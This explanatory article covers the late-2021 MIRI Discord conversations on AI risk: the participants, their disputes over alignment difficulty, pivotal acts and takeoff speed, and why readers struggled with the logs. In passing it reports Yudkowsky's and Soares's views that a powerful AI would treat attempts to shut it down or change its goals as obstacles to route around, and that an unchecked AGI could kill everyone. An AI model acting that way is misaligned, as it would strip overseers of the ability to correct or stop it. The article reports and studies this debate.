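# Why the published 2021 MIRI Discord conversations were hard for readers to follow

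## What was published and in what form

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chat logs about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosted the chats on Discord, a group-messaging service, in autumn 2021 and published the logs between November 2021 and the end of February 2022. In most of them, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues with researchers who also worry about AI but are less pessimistic than he is. Many readers valued the logs, and many found them long, confusing or frustrating.

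MIRI dates its founding to 2000, when Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins set it up as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 Yudkowsky had concluded that such an AI would not automatically share human values, and the institute turned to the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, which the field now calls alignment. His blog posts over the following years led to the discussion forum LessWrong, one of the sites that later carried the Discord logs. The institute took its present name in 2013. By 2020 its leaders had become pessimistic about alignment research, including their own.

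The other main speakers came from other organizations. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the series page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Rohin Shah at the AI company DeepMind, Carl Shulman at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Ajeya Cotra at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center. Richard Ngo had joined OpenAI by the time the page went up. Beth Barnes, Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk, also took part. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted the series, and he notes in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, the series page on LessWrong, that Matthew Graves helped with much of the formatting.

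Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky. The first log, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), starts with a session on 5 September. The two typed in blocks of about 90 minutes with a lunch break between, while spectators read along and could comment during the break. Soares mostly kept quiet, but he called the breaks and, during the first one, named the point on which he thought the two disagreed. They stopped shortly after 14:30 by the log's timestamps, when it was half past eleven at night for Ngo.

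### The two disputes

Ngo and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how hard it is to align a powerful AI. Yudkowsky thinks any AI strong enough to protect the world from other AIs will by default be dangerous enough to destroy it. Ngo thinks AI systems may become very good at science, including alignment research, well before they start to seek power, and that people could use them to solve alignment in time.

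Much of this argument depends on the idea of a pivotal act, which in the logs means an action with an advanced AI that prevents any later AI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky expects that once someone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, there will be at best three months to two years in which only a few actors have it. After that, he expects that too many will have it, and one of them will keep making its AGI more powerful until it kills everyone. He concludes that one of the early few has to use its AGI to stop the rest. His stock example is a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines that melts all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. This example stands in for a different act that he did not name, though he told Ngo that it would be easier to align an AI to perform it. Ngo suggested an AI that makes progress on alignment faster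 than humans can, and Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would already need to be extremely well aligned.

Newcomers will also not guess what "consequentialism" means in the logs. In ethics, it is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Yudkowsky uses it for a kind of process, one that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output", a phrase MIRI quotes on its index page. A cat is a modest example. It tends to catch the mouse wherever the mouse runs, so something in the cat is finding movements that lead to that result. In this sense of the word, it matters little who carries out the plan. When Ngo asked about a system that only writes plans for people to read, Yudkowsky answered that the danger comes from the search that found the plan.

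Soares, setting out Yudkowsky's view as he understood it, compared such a plan to a laser aimed at a small and distant target, which has to refocus its beam in fog and redirect it when mirrors get in the way. People who try to shut the AI down are more fog, and people who try to change its goals are more mirrors. On this view, alignment means asking for a plan that copes with every disturbance except the ones its operators cause, which Soares called a very unnatural sort of object.

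Speakers in the logs often ask each other whether something is a "crux", meaning a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. In the standard example, from LessWrong's *Double-Crux*, two people disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in because one believes there are crocodiles in the water and the other does not. They would agree about the lake if they agreed about the crocodiles. During the first break, Soares proposed as a crux whether a system able to perform a pivotal act would, by default, use its outputs to optimise the future. Ngo accepted it for the pivotal act of doing better alignment research and perhaps for some others, but not for all of them.

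With Christiano the subject is takeoff, the passage from present-day AI to AI that can transform or destroy the world. In MIRI's summary, Christiano expects a soft takeoff: the essential technology already exists in systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and steady scaling over the coming decades will raise its impact gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky expects a hard one: nobody yet knows how to build AGI, and when somebody finds out, it will probably come as a surprise and move very quickly to world-saving or world-ending abilities. (Both descriptions come from one party to the dispute.)

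Christiano had stated his position in measurable terms in a 2018 article, *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky criticizes passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year. In Yudkowsky's "mainline", the specific future he thinks most likely, growth stays at 5 percent a year until everyone dies within seconds. The term "slow takeoff", another name for soft takeoff, can mislead, because Christiano's article presents it as the view on which AI has a larger impact sooner, since the economy changes before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky thought this framing was disingenuous.

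### The logs and their dates

The series has fifteen entries in three parts. Twelve are logs. The remaining entries are an essay by Yudkowsky, written as a fictional dialogue, against forecasting AGI from comparisons with biology; a reply to it by Karnofsky; and a closing question thread. MIRI gives these dates for the conversations behind the twelve logs:

| Part | Main speakers | Dates (2021) | Subject |
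|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ngo, Yudkowsky | 5–12 September | Pivotal acts and consequentialism |
| One | Ngo, Yudkowsky | 14 September | Whether "consequentialism" helps to predict what AI will do |
| One | Christiano, Yudkowsky | 14–15 September | Hard or soft takeoff |
| One | Tallinn, Soares, Yudkowsky | 18–20 September | Comments on the talks with Ngo |
| Two | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | 20–21 September | Takeoff and styles of forecasting |
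| Two | Shulman, Yudkowsky | 21–22 September | Trend lines and AI's economic effects |
| Two | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | 22–24 September | Early prototypes and concrete predictions |
| Two | A larger group | 23 September – 2 October | General rules for forecasting technology |
| Three | Ngo, with comments by others | 25 September | Ngo's own case, in writing |
| Three | Ngo, Yudkowsky | 4 October | Shallow and deep thinking; pivotal acts |
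| Three | Christiano, Yudkowsky | 19 October – 27 November | Near-term predictions; human intelligence |
| Three | Shah, Yudkowsky | 6–14 November | Why alignment might generalise less well than capabilities |

The series is only roughly in chronological order. Ngo wrote his case while the larger group was still talking, and the last log ended before the second-to-last one did.

On 11 November 2021, MIRI posted a chat from early September between Yudkowsky (2021) and invitees, "partially redacted and lightly edited", with the other participants anonymous by default. The first log proper followed on 15 November, nearly two weeks before Christiano and Yudkowsky finished their last exchange. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) lists eight of the twelve as released, and a ninth, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), had gone up on MIRI's blog on 14 December. MIRI released the last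 posts on 28 February 2022, going by the date of its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), and invited the public to put questions to several of the participants on LessWrong on 2 March. The organisers wrote in *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022) that the session was meant to help people digest the series and to follow up threads of interest.

### How the text is laid out

A log looks much like the chat window it came from. The writer's surname and a clock time appear above each message, and emoji reactions appear in brackets. Section numbers continue from one post to the next, so the takeoff log starts at section 5.5. Anyone who follows a link straight to *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* sees 9.14 as the first heading. The next log starts at 10.2, and the final one at 19.

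Each log has a colour key at the top, which varies with the material. The first log has one colour for chat by Ngo and Yudkowsky, another for everyone else's chat, a third for text from Google Docs and a fourth for comments on that text. In the first log with Christiano and Cotra, Cotra has her own colour. The final log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), has colours for emails and follow-ups because it opens with a summary that Shah had emailed to Ngo and Yudkowsky to check. The editors split the email and placed the replies between the pieces.

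The Google Doc text comes from summaries that Ngo wrote after the sessions, which other participants then commented on. The editors put both the summaries and the comments into the log. For example, Ngo had summarised Yudkowsky as believing that our alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected on 8 September that this amounted to lying down and dying; he meant that they are not on course to be good enough. Ngo reworded the sentence. The next day, Yudkowsky objected that the word "will" made a conditional forecast sound like fate. Ngo added "on our current trajectory" on 10 September, and Yudkowsky agreed. The log shows the discarded wordings next to the final one, with the comments underneath, and then returns to the conversation of 8 September. Ngo's written case, one of the twelve logs, consists mainly of a document and comments of this kind.

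### What the editors changed

MIRI's index page describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw" and as a relatively unfiltered snapshot of the debates. At the top of the first log, the editors call the transcripts a complete record of several Discord channels that MIRI had made for the discussion, and say they tried to edit "as little as possible". They fixed typos and "a handful of confusingly-worded sentences", and added some paragraph breaks and the figures and links that speakers had referred to. The only substantive content they removed was the names of people who preferred not to be cited.

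The editors also reordered some messages "for clarity and conversational flow" and marked those places with extra timestamps. Where a conversation had moved from one channel to another, they combined some of the logs.

The record is so complete that the first log keeps the arrangements for the next session, including Ngo's change of time zone and the hour before which Yudkowsky was trying not to eat. That log also includes a preface, numbered section 0, which Yudkowsky wrote on 6 November, after the September conversation. The preface has some notes on how the new format had gone and a request about how to summarise him.

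### The index page and the reading list

Readers could get some help from MIRI's index page, which has a summary of each log in one to three points, the dates of the conversation, and links to copies on the MIRI blog, LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. The summaries are clear and short, and the definition of consequentialism and the account of the takeoff dispute given above are both based on them. The first log itself does not open with a summary. Most entries on the index page also link to an audio version, but Peter Barnett was dissatisfied with the existing recordings and made an AI-generated set, which he released as a podcast, *2021 MIRI Conversations* (2025).

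The index page also has a list of older background material. MIRI names six works there:

- *Rationality: A–Z*, the book made from Yudkowsky's blog posts
- *Inadequate Equilibria*, his book on why institutions fail at things they could do better
- *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom
- "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start", a talk by Yudkowsky
- "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay by Yudkowsky
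- the "Security Mindset" dialogues, in two parts, also by Yudkowsky

Three of these are books, and Yudkowsky wrote everything on the list except *Superintelligence*. MIRI adds two recent pieces for context, which also set out MIRI's views: the anonymised September chat and Soares's comments on a report about power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* is not on the list, although one of the logs is largely a commentary on it. Someone who did all the recommended reading would have known Yudkowsky's vocabulary much better than that of the people he was arguing with.

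## What readers reported

Most recorded reader reactions to the logs are in the comments beneath them on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). Others are in the "ask me anything" (AMA) thread that closed the series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA discussion*, and in detailed notes by one reader, Issa Rice. The complaints fall into five groups: the logs were too long, the raw chat was hard to follow, speakers left terms unexplained, they relied on unstated intuitions, and they talked past each other. Some readers also disliked Yudkowsky's tone, which is a separate issue from whether they could follow him.

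Readers who complained about the conversations often praised them too. One reader began a comment on Ngo and Yudkowsky's 14 September log about AI capability gains with "This was frustrating to read" and ended it by calling the log "fantastic content".

### Length and the chat format

A reader in the AMA thread admired the openness of the conversations but pointed out that LessWrong put the series at 198,846 words, which they compared to a decent-sized novel. They asked whether anyone was thinking of investing heavily in summaries so that people could get involved without reading it all. The person who had written the short summaries on MIRI's index page replied that these were extremely cursory. They did not plan to do more but were keen for others to try. They would rather see partial summaries that go deep and give the summariser's own view than a complete, impersonal one. Such summaries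 would suit people who already knew the logs more than the newcomers the reader had in mind.

Under the capability gains log, another commenter made a point about evolution, then said they had not read "these 500 pages of dialogues" and that somebody had probably made the point already.

Under one of the EA Forum logs with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a commenter who found the series "long and difficult to read" pointed other readers to an exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky in the LessWrong comments, describing it as crisp, substantive and comparatively readable. This was probably the exchange beneath Yudkowsky and Christiano's takeoff log. In that exchange, Christiano first offers to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, then explains why he expects the two of them to disagree about the near future. Yudkowsky replies by summing up both positions on takeoff in one sentence.

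These are the same two men in the same dispute, and they don't settle it there either. But each writes several paragraphs at a time and states his position near the top, which may be why this reader found it easier to follow. Some of the appeal may have been the friction between them, because the recommendation came with a joke about Christiano losing patience. A second commenter replied that the log itself had plenty of friction, and explained why in two sentences. Yudkowsky kept saying that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, should have surprised anyone with Christiano's view. Christiano wanted him either to stop claiming this as a success or to name similar events to bet on.

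The clearest evidence that the chat format was hard to follow comes from people who listened to the logs instead of reading them. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that reads forum posts aloud in a synthetic voice, had recorded the logs with a single voice, so listeners had to catch the surname before each message to know who was talking. A comment on the EA Forum, *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*, asked for a different voice for each person, and someone on LessWrong mentioned a bounty of about $230 for anyone who would make such a recording.

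One LessWrong commenter listened to the recordings as they were and found them "pretty easy to follow". The commenter also called the podcast's software "our platform" and regretted having no time to manage the change of voices, so this favourable report came from someone who helped run the podcast.

### Terms and intuitions

In the AMA thread, a reader who had felt fairly confident that they knew what "corrigibility" meant wrote that the newer logs had left them less sure. The word means, roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The reader asked what concrete behaviour to expect from a corrigible agent, and especially hoped for an answer from Yudkowsky or someone else who had helped invent the term.

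Even people much closer to the conversations than ordinary readers had trouble with the term "mainline". In March 2022, after the last log had come out, one commenter wrote that it was a poor concept for describing probabilities over the future, except in unusual cases, and that they might not understand what it meant. This was probably Christiano, since the next person to reply mentions having written before seeing "Paul's response". Another commenter tried to define it as a confident view of one particular future that you can use to answer very different questions consistently. This seemed such an obviously bad way to reason that the commenter suspected they had misunderstood the term. If one of the main speakers was still unsure of the word, ordinary readers had little chance of learning it from the chat.

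Readers can also understand every word and still miss the point. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, noticed that Yudkowsky repeatedly tells Ngo that he is missing a concept Yudkowsky doesn't know how to explain. Wentworth called this "an extremely frustrating thing to be told repeatedly" and praised Ngo's patience. He is sympathetic to Yudkowsky because he thinks he has one of these concepts himself, which is how to recognise theories that will keep working in new cases. But he apologised for having no quick way to explain it either, and recommended some exercises and classes in physics and economics.

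Another reader in the AMA thread was "still very vague" about Yudkowsky's main counterargument to Ngo. They had learned its conclusion from the logs and could state it, but they did not understand why alignment research should need a search powerful enough to be deadly, when part of the work looked to them like a mathematics problem. One person who replied said they did not know where to start, then attempted an explanation.

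### Talking past each other

The comments on the capability gains log contain several attempts to work out why Ngo and Yudkowsky kept missing each other. A commenter with the username adamShimi borrowed the idea of a type mismatch from programming, where a function expects one kind of object and receives another. On this account, Ngo was asking a reasonable question about method: why should anyone take Yudkowsky's word for his theory? Yudkowsky took it as a demand that he show more modesty, and answered that. (adamShimi had read only the part of the log about how to reason, and had skimmed the rest.)

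dxu, another commenter, could not work out what Ngo's objections were. In that log, Ngo presses Yudkowsky for predictions that expected utility theory made in advance. This is the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks the option whose results are best on average, weighted by their probability. dxu wanted to know where Ngo thought the theory would fail and found no answer. Ngo replied that dxu was right about this. In his view, most theories that try to unify so many different things are too vague to be wrong, and he wanted evidence that Yudkowsky's was precise enough to fail. dxu had been searching the log for an objection that Ngo didn't hold.

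Yudkowsky conceded part of the problem in the same thread. He called Ngo "an innocent bystander" in many ways, because much of what Yudkowsky had been saying was not mainly aimed at Ngo. Readers who took each message as a reply to the one above it would therefore sometimes have been wrong. This may help explain why one person complained that a question needing only a yes or no got a longer answer.

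The participants soon heard about these reactions. On 25 November, when the conversations were nearly over, Bensinger copied extracts from the public discussion of the capability gains log into the Discord. The extracts now appear at the start of Shah and Yudkowsky's log.

The commenter who had found that log frustrating thought a hidden crux was how far humanity's chances depend on the technology it can build with AI that is not yet dangerous. The commenter had a rough idea of Ngo's answer but could not work out Yudkowsky's. Rice found much the same crux in the log, but had trouble working out Ngo's answer rather than Yudkowsky's.

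### Issa Rice's notes on two logs

Issa Rice's personal wiki has a page with a table that summarizes the logs in one column and gives Rice's own thoughts in another. The table has entries for the capability gains log and Ngo's written statement of his view, but the row for the takeoff log is empty. Rice recorded what each text seemed to argue as well as how it felt to read, so these notes are easier to check against the logs than a passing comment is.

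Rice counted five main topics in the capability gains log:

- whether "consequentialism" and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves its own design) are abstractions that apply to the real world, or whether the real world is messier than that
- what Yudkowsky got wrong in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson
- whether the concept of utility helps in analysing advanced AI
- how competently governments will respond to AI, with Covid-19 and the subprime mortgage crisis as evidence
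- whether there will be a period of rapid economic growth from "pre-scary" AI before the "scary" kind appears

Rice found it frustrating that the conversation jumps between topics, and thought the speakers spent too much time on principles of reasoning and not enough on their disagreements about AI itself. Ngo mostly didn't state his opinions, so Rice couldn't see why he was asking the questions he chose, which made the conversation feel "jerky". Rice thought Soares did a lot of good framing as moderator, but wished Soares had been more heavy-handed in proposing topics and making the speakers stick to them.

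The log supports much of this. Towards the end, Yudkowsky wrote that he wasn't sure what Ngo was trying to get at. A minute later, Soares guessed in brackets that Ngo wanted to know whether humanity would spend some time with systems that could dramatically raise world output and, if not, how anyone could be confident of that now. Ngo confirmed that this was roughly right. A few minutes later, Soares added that much of Ngo's hope lay in that period, since people could learn practical alignment at the start of it and perhaps save the world midway through. Readers therefore learn a central part of Ngo's position from a bracketed aside by the moderator, which Ngo endorsed only with a thumbs-up emoji.

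The speakers also shared some of Rice's dissatisfaction. Soares closed the session by saying that this round had seemed a bit more frustrating than earlier ones and that a couple of Ngo's points had not quite come across. Yudkowsky wished for at least one session on concrete details only. He then said he was surprised at how badly he had done at staying concrete, and nominated Soares to point out when he or both of them stopped being concrete, the same remedy Rice proposed.

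Despite the frustration, Rice came away with a usable account of the dispute and credited Soares for it. In that account, the dispute was about whether AI that is not scary can end the period of acute risk, and whether there will be a longish stretch of pre-scary AI from which people can learn how to align the scary kind. Rice also picked up the most concrete answer in the log. Ngo had asked for the least impressive technology that Yudkowsky's view strongly rules out before AGI kills everyone, and Yudkowsky named an AI that produces two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, and puts them on a plate.

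Rice had trouble following Ngo's written statement, which was meant to set out Ngo's own case and so should have supplied the missing opinions. Rice expected an explicit argument for optimism but found "a meandering sequence of points", most with no obvious bearing on optimism. At the end, Rice wondered "What even is the case here?" and had to go back through the post several times to piece one together.

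In Rice's reconstruction, Ngo's argument begins with the difficulty of AGI. Ngo separates training an AI on particular tasks from open-ended training, in which the AI learns by trial and reward in a rich environment. Only open-ended training leads to catastrophe, and it is much harder, because feedback from the real world is slow and good artificial environments are difficult to build. This leaves time for AI to automate more and more tasks, and for some systems to misbehave in ways that convince governments of the danger. The United States and China then stop AI progress everywhere outside a joint project. Ngo thinks this takes about as much competence as banning chemical and biological weapons did.

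Rice put a question mark after the step about stopping progress, said the whole argument came from reading between the lines, and was still unsure of having understood it. Some of the difficulty came from the order of Ngo's points and from a conclusion he left for the reader to draw. The pace of live chat can't explain it, because Ngo wrote this text as a document.

### The survey on the takeoff log

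One reader tried to measure what the takeoff log had done to people's opinions. The survey asked respondents to place themselves on a scale from 1 (agreement with Christiano) to 9 (agreement with Yudkowsky), as they stood before reading and after. There were 35 answers. The mean rose from 5.2 to 6.06 and the median from 5 to 7, a shift towards Yudkowsky. The reader who ran it hoped that the result would help to show whether more such discussions were worth having. (The first announcement of the results had the scale the wrong way round, and another reader had to ask which man had gained.)

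The survey measured how far readers were persuaded, not how well they understood the log. One respondent found the post "incredibly confusing" and had not really changed their view, because they couldn't clearly say what Yudkowsky's model was or how he differed from Christiano. Their score would be the same as that of a reader who followed every step and remained unconvinced. Similarly, someone who moved two points towards Yudkowsky may have done so because they misread the log.

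Commenters offered reasons for the shift that have little to do with clarity. One pointed out that Yudkowsky had made lots of arguments in the log and Christiano almost none. When Christiano joined the chat, the two were describing their beliefs to find a bet, so he had no particular reason to defend his. The arguments for his side were mostly in his 2018 article. Another commenter thought that people predictably move towards whichever case they have just read because they don't allow for arguments they haven't heard.

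The log was harder to use for readers who wanted to compare two positions, because it gave many reasons for one and mostly conclusions for the other. One respondent suggested that it would have been better to present the points of agreement first.

The 35 respondents were also an unusual group, because taking part meant getting through the third log of the series and then going on to the comments. One reader asked there how this affected the sample. Most respondents probably gave both ratings after they had finished reading, so their "before" ratings were from memory. The log has 177 comments on LessWrong, but one person can write many comments, and the number of readers who saw the survey and ignored it is unknown.

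### Readers who valued the logs

LessWrong's moderators "curate" posts that they want more people to read, and add a note explaining why. They curated the first log, and the moderator who wrote the note praised its treatment of how intelligence works and how much the conversation tries to bridge large inferential distances. An inferential distance is the number of unshared steps between what a speaker takes for granted and what the listener already accepts. The moderator acknowledged that Yudkowsky had found it difficult to cover the whole distance, but thought that bridging some of it was quite valuable, and was pleased even by the progress the two men had made on how far apart they were.

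The moderators also curated the closing AMA thread and described the entire sequence as "quite valuable" in their note. One person in that thread had finished reading all the conversations a few hours earlier and had no follow-up questions, "except maybe 'now what?'".

A commenter on the takeoff log reported gaining a much better sense of Yudkowsky's perspective, especially his claim that AI progress usually surprises people even when somebody can draw a trend line through it afterwards. The commenter thought they could have learned much of this earlier by reading one of his older works more carefully. A reader of the first log needed an hour to absorb the first 90 minutes of chat, and was fascinated that the two men could move so fast without losing context.

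The most probing favourable account came more than a year later, in LessWrong's review of posts from 2021. The reviewer thought the first log might be the best and agreed with what Yudkowsky and Soares said in it. They still felt confused about how to relate to the series, because the argument was "kind of closed off". If the problem is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, much of what people call alignment research stops looking useful, and many people's jobs and funding depend on his being wrong. The reviewer regretted having invested over the previous two years in a community whose plans assume he is wrong. They thought that engaging more closely with the logs, or having a more accessible version, might have prevented this.

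This reviewer used "accessible" to mean more than easy to follow. In the logs, people who disagree with Yudkowsky keep asking him why some alternative wouldn't work. The reviewer wanted conversations that start from his premises and cover what to do next, for example between Yudkowsky and Soares or between Yudkowsky and Wentworth, and thought these would have given readers more permission to take the conclusions seriously. The person whose only question was "now what?" had run into the same gap, and neither of them had much trouble with the argument itself.

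The reviewer had helped edit an early version of the log, so they were not a typical reader. They also reviewed the capability gains log, and acknowledged that it had frustrating parts where communication "didn't go perfectly". They still valued it for some of the best aids to intuition on "consequentialism" in AI systems. It also helped them understand, better than earlier explanations had, that most correct theories make no amazing new predictions and simply unify predictions that people had already made for shallower reasons. Other readers of that log had found the same discussion frustrating.

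### Readers who gave up

Five or ten complaints in the comments can't show how common a difficulty was, and neither can the thanks, because people who stop reading early rarely comment to say so. The EA Forum commenter with the shortcut comes closest to representing them. *AI views and disagreements AMA* invited questions from anyone, whether or not they had read the whole sequence, so the organisers evidently expected that many people would not finish.

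Readers who had no difficulty are also easy to miss. Many of the comments under the logs are about AI and don't mention how the text reads. Under the first log, several people argue over whether the limited size of the human genome explains why children have to relearn what their parents knew. They presumably followed the passage that started the argument and saw no reason to say so.

The comments are a better guide to where readers got lost than to why. When a reader reports that a particular speaker never stated his view, or that a particular word stayed unclear, anyone can check the log. But a reader who has lost track of the discussion can't easily tell whether the answer was missing or appeared forty messages later.

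## Length, message order and layout

The series is 198,846 words long by LessWrong's count, which would take an adult reading at average speed about 14 hours. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) reviewed 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so most would need about 11 to 19 hours. People who read English as a second language are slower.

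A reading time of 14 hours is enough to explain why some people stopped early or commented without having read everything. But that estimate is probably too low, because several of the older reading tests that Brysbaert describes used short, easy passages, and the logs are long and difficult.

The reader who needed an hour to absorb the first 90 minutes of chat gives some idea of the difference. Those 90 minutes come to roughly 4,000 words, which an average reader gets through in about 17 minutes. At this reader's pace, the whole series would take about 50 hours. (This is one person's report about one passage, and "absorb" presumably includes stopping to think.)

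So the number of words accounts for less than a third of that hour. The reader didn't say what took up the rest. Difficult ideas and unfamiliar terms must have taken some of it, but the arrangement of the messages can also slow a reader down, even in a five-minute passage.

### Twenty minutes on 5 September

Ngo and Yudkowsky often typed at the same time, so their messages crossed. The editors usually gathered one man's messages there into a block, put all the timestamps at the top, and printed the other man's messages underneath. The stretch from 11:21 to 11:41 in Ngo and Yudkowsky's first session shows the effect on the conversation.

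At 11:21 and 11:22, Ngo suggested that people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less "agentic", meaning roughly that they pursue goals less. He asked whether this was a crux. Yudkowsky's answer has three paragraphs and two timestamps, 11:27 and 11:33. It ends with the comparison that a system trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, whether you like it or not. Underneath, Ngo asks whether Yudkowsky's model rules out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone.

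Anyone reading down the page will take this question as a reply to the comparison. On that reading, Ngo has just heard that abilities come in bundles and is asking about one ability on its own. Depending on their sympathies, readers will think he has either found a good test case or missed the point.

Ngo had done neither, because his question is stamped 11:32. If the editors kept Yudkowsky's own messages in order, the paragraph about cars arrived at 11:33. It is also unclear how much of the answer Ngo had read when he asked, because the log doesn't show which timestamp belongs to which paragraph. The middle paragraph, about Yudkowsky's old debate with Hanson, could have arrived before or after the question.

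The next two blocks overlap in the same way. Yudkowsky's has the timestamps 11:34 and 11:39, and Ngo's has 11:36 and 11:40. Here are the two orders side by side, on the assumption that each timestamp belongs to one message:

| Order in the published log | Order of sending |
|---|---|
| Ngo, 11:21 | Ngo, 11:21 |
| Ngo, 11:22 | Ngo, 11:22 |
| Yudkowsky, 11:27: starts his answer | Yudkowsky, 11:27: starts his answer |
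| **Yudkowsky, 11:33: ends with red and blue cars** | **Ngo, 11:32: asks about mathematics** |
| **Ngo, 11:32: asks about mathematics** | **Yudkowsky, 11:33: ends with red and blue cars** |
| Yudkowsky, 11:34: replies about mathematics | Yudkowsky, 11:34: replies about mathematics |
| **Yudkowsky, 11:39: ends with a textbook from the future** | **Ngo, 11:36: imagines an AI that proves theorems** |
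| **Ngo, 11:36: imagines an AI that proves theorems** | **Yudkowsky, 11:39: ends with a textbook from the future** |
| Ngo, 11:40: finishes his point | Ngo, 11:40: finishes his point |
| Yudkowsky, 11:41 | Yudkowsky, 11:41 |

Only two pairs of messages have changed places, but the second swap also makes Ngo look less attentive than he was. Yudkowsky's block ends with an aside about a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with methods reliable enough to build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. Ngo's block then begins "Hmm, so suppose we train an AI to prove mathematical theorems", as if he were ignoring the textbook, but he had sent the start of that block three minutes before Yudkowsky finished.

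MIRI disclosed the swaps in its note at the top of the log. The editors had a good reason for them, because the order of sending would also have misled readers. The paragraph about cars is more than 150 words long, so Yudkowsky must have started typing it before Ngo's question appeared. If it had been printed directly below that question, it would have looked like a good answer to it. The editors' version keeps each man's train of thought together, but a reader who wants to know who was answering what has to remember the note, compare the timestamps, and guess where one message ended and the next began.

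Blocks overlap like this at least three more times in the same day's session. Just after 12:09, Yudkowsky writes that he hasn't had much luck explaining what different mental abilities have in common. Ngo offers to help by setting out what he thinks Yudkowsky's position is. In his next line, Ngo writes that he isn't optimistic about this helping, given what Yudkowsky has said.

Ngo makes an offer and then has second thoughts, probably in response to the last message in Yudkowsky's block, where Yudkowsky says that a more abstract way of making his point hasn't worked on people either. The two blocks have six timestamps between 12:09 and 12:13, but the log prints that message above Ngo's offer instead of between the offer and the second thoughts. As a result, Ngo seems to talk himself out of his own suggestion.

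Ngo's block at 13:20 opens with a paragraph on whether an AI could stumble into modelling itself by accident. This continues a point Yudkowsky made at 13:19, but the two are separated by a block in which Yudkowsky discusses whether an AI scientist needs to have any causal impact on the world. Ngo gets to that subject only in his last paragraph, so his first one seems to change the subject back.

Readers can tell which message a speaker is answering when he quotes it. At 14:28, for example, Ngo pasted in something Yudkowsky had written 16 minutes earlier and asked his question below it.

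The swaps affect how well each man seems to be listening, though they don't change what either believed. Some of the readers who thought the two were talking past each other may have been looking at crossed messages. This explanation has limits, because most blocks in the session don't overlap, and the speakers also complained of not getting through to each other. A shorter log wouldn't have helped here, since the passage from 11:21 to 11:41 is only about a thousand words long.

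### Several subjects at once

With three people in the chat, a message can end up under the wrong remark even when nobody has moved it. At 13:53 on 21 September, Christiano told Yudkowsky that the important part of their dispute was the "jumpiness" Yudkowsky imagined in AI progress. Cotra replied that it wasn't obvious to her that Yudkowsky imagined much more of it than Christiano did. Yudkowsky's next message, "Indeed! We observed this jumpiness with hominids," appears under Cotra's reply but seems to answer Christiano.

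In the published order, Yudkowsky's "Indeed!" looks like agreement with Cotra, but the rest of his message makes sense only as a reply to Christiano. Cotra then continued her own point without acknowledging his message. A minute later, Christiano wrote in brackets that Discord is "not a great place for threaded conversations".

The conversation got busier after 14:12. Within about two minutes, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Cotra discussed whether regulators would let AI build houses, whether a late rush of human investment could speed up takeoff, and what it meant that Google already used machine learning to share out work among its AI chips. Christiano wrote that he didn't really understand why Yudkowsky kept talking about houses and healthcare. Yudkowsky's reply starts with "Because", but it comes three messages after the question, and one of the messages in between is a question to him from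 Cotra.

Later that afternoon, the speakers themselves lost track of the argument. At 14:24, Cotra asked how much of Yudkowsky's view depended on his belief that bigger brains were not the main change between chimps and humans, which led to a long discussion of elephants, dinosaurs and birds. At 14:35, Yudkowsky suspected that they were drifting from Christiano's crux, and Cotra agreed and apologised for "hijacking" the conversation. They were still on the subject more than half an hour later, when Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued for an important change in brains between dinosaurs and humans, but not yet for one between chimps and humans.

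Yudkowsky replied that his model didn't require one in the same way. Christiano asked whether that wasn't exactly what they were discussing, and Yudkowsky said he hadn't thought so. Cotra pasted in her original question, which she had asked 45 minutes earlier. Yudkowsky apologised for reading it differently. Two minutes later he decided that he had probably understood it at the time and then forgotten it while arguing about a smaller point.

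Yudkowsky was one of only three people talking, and the question was addressed to him. A reader with less background is even less likely to remember which question is still unanswered.

### A document inside a log

Tallinn read the September conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky and wrote up his comments in a Google Doc on 18 September, almost two months before the first log came out. He meant the comments as a record of how the debate came across to a reader. He noted near the top that the debate now branched in several directions, and suspected that "a strong distillation step is needed to make it coherent and publishable". By distillation he meant rewriting the material to be shorter and better organised.

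The editors published Tallinn's document as part of a log, with other people's comments inserted after the lines they refer to. Tallinn comments on a debate from earlier in the month, Yudkowsky picks out a phrase of Tallinn's and comments on that, and the two then reply to each other, sometimes a week later.

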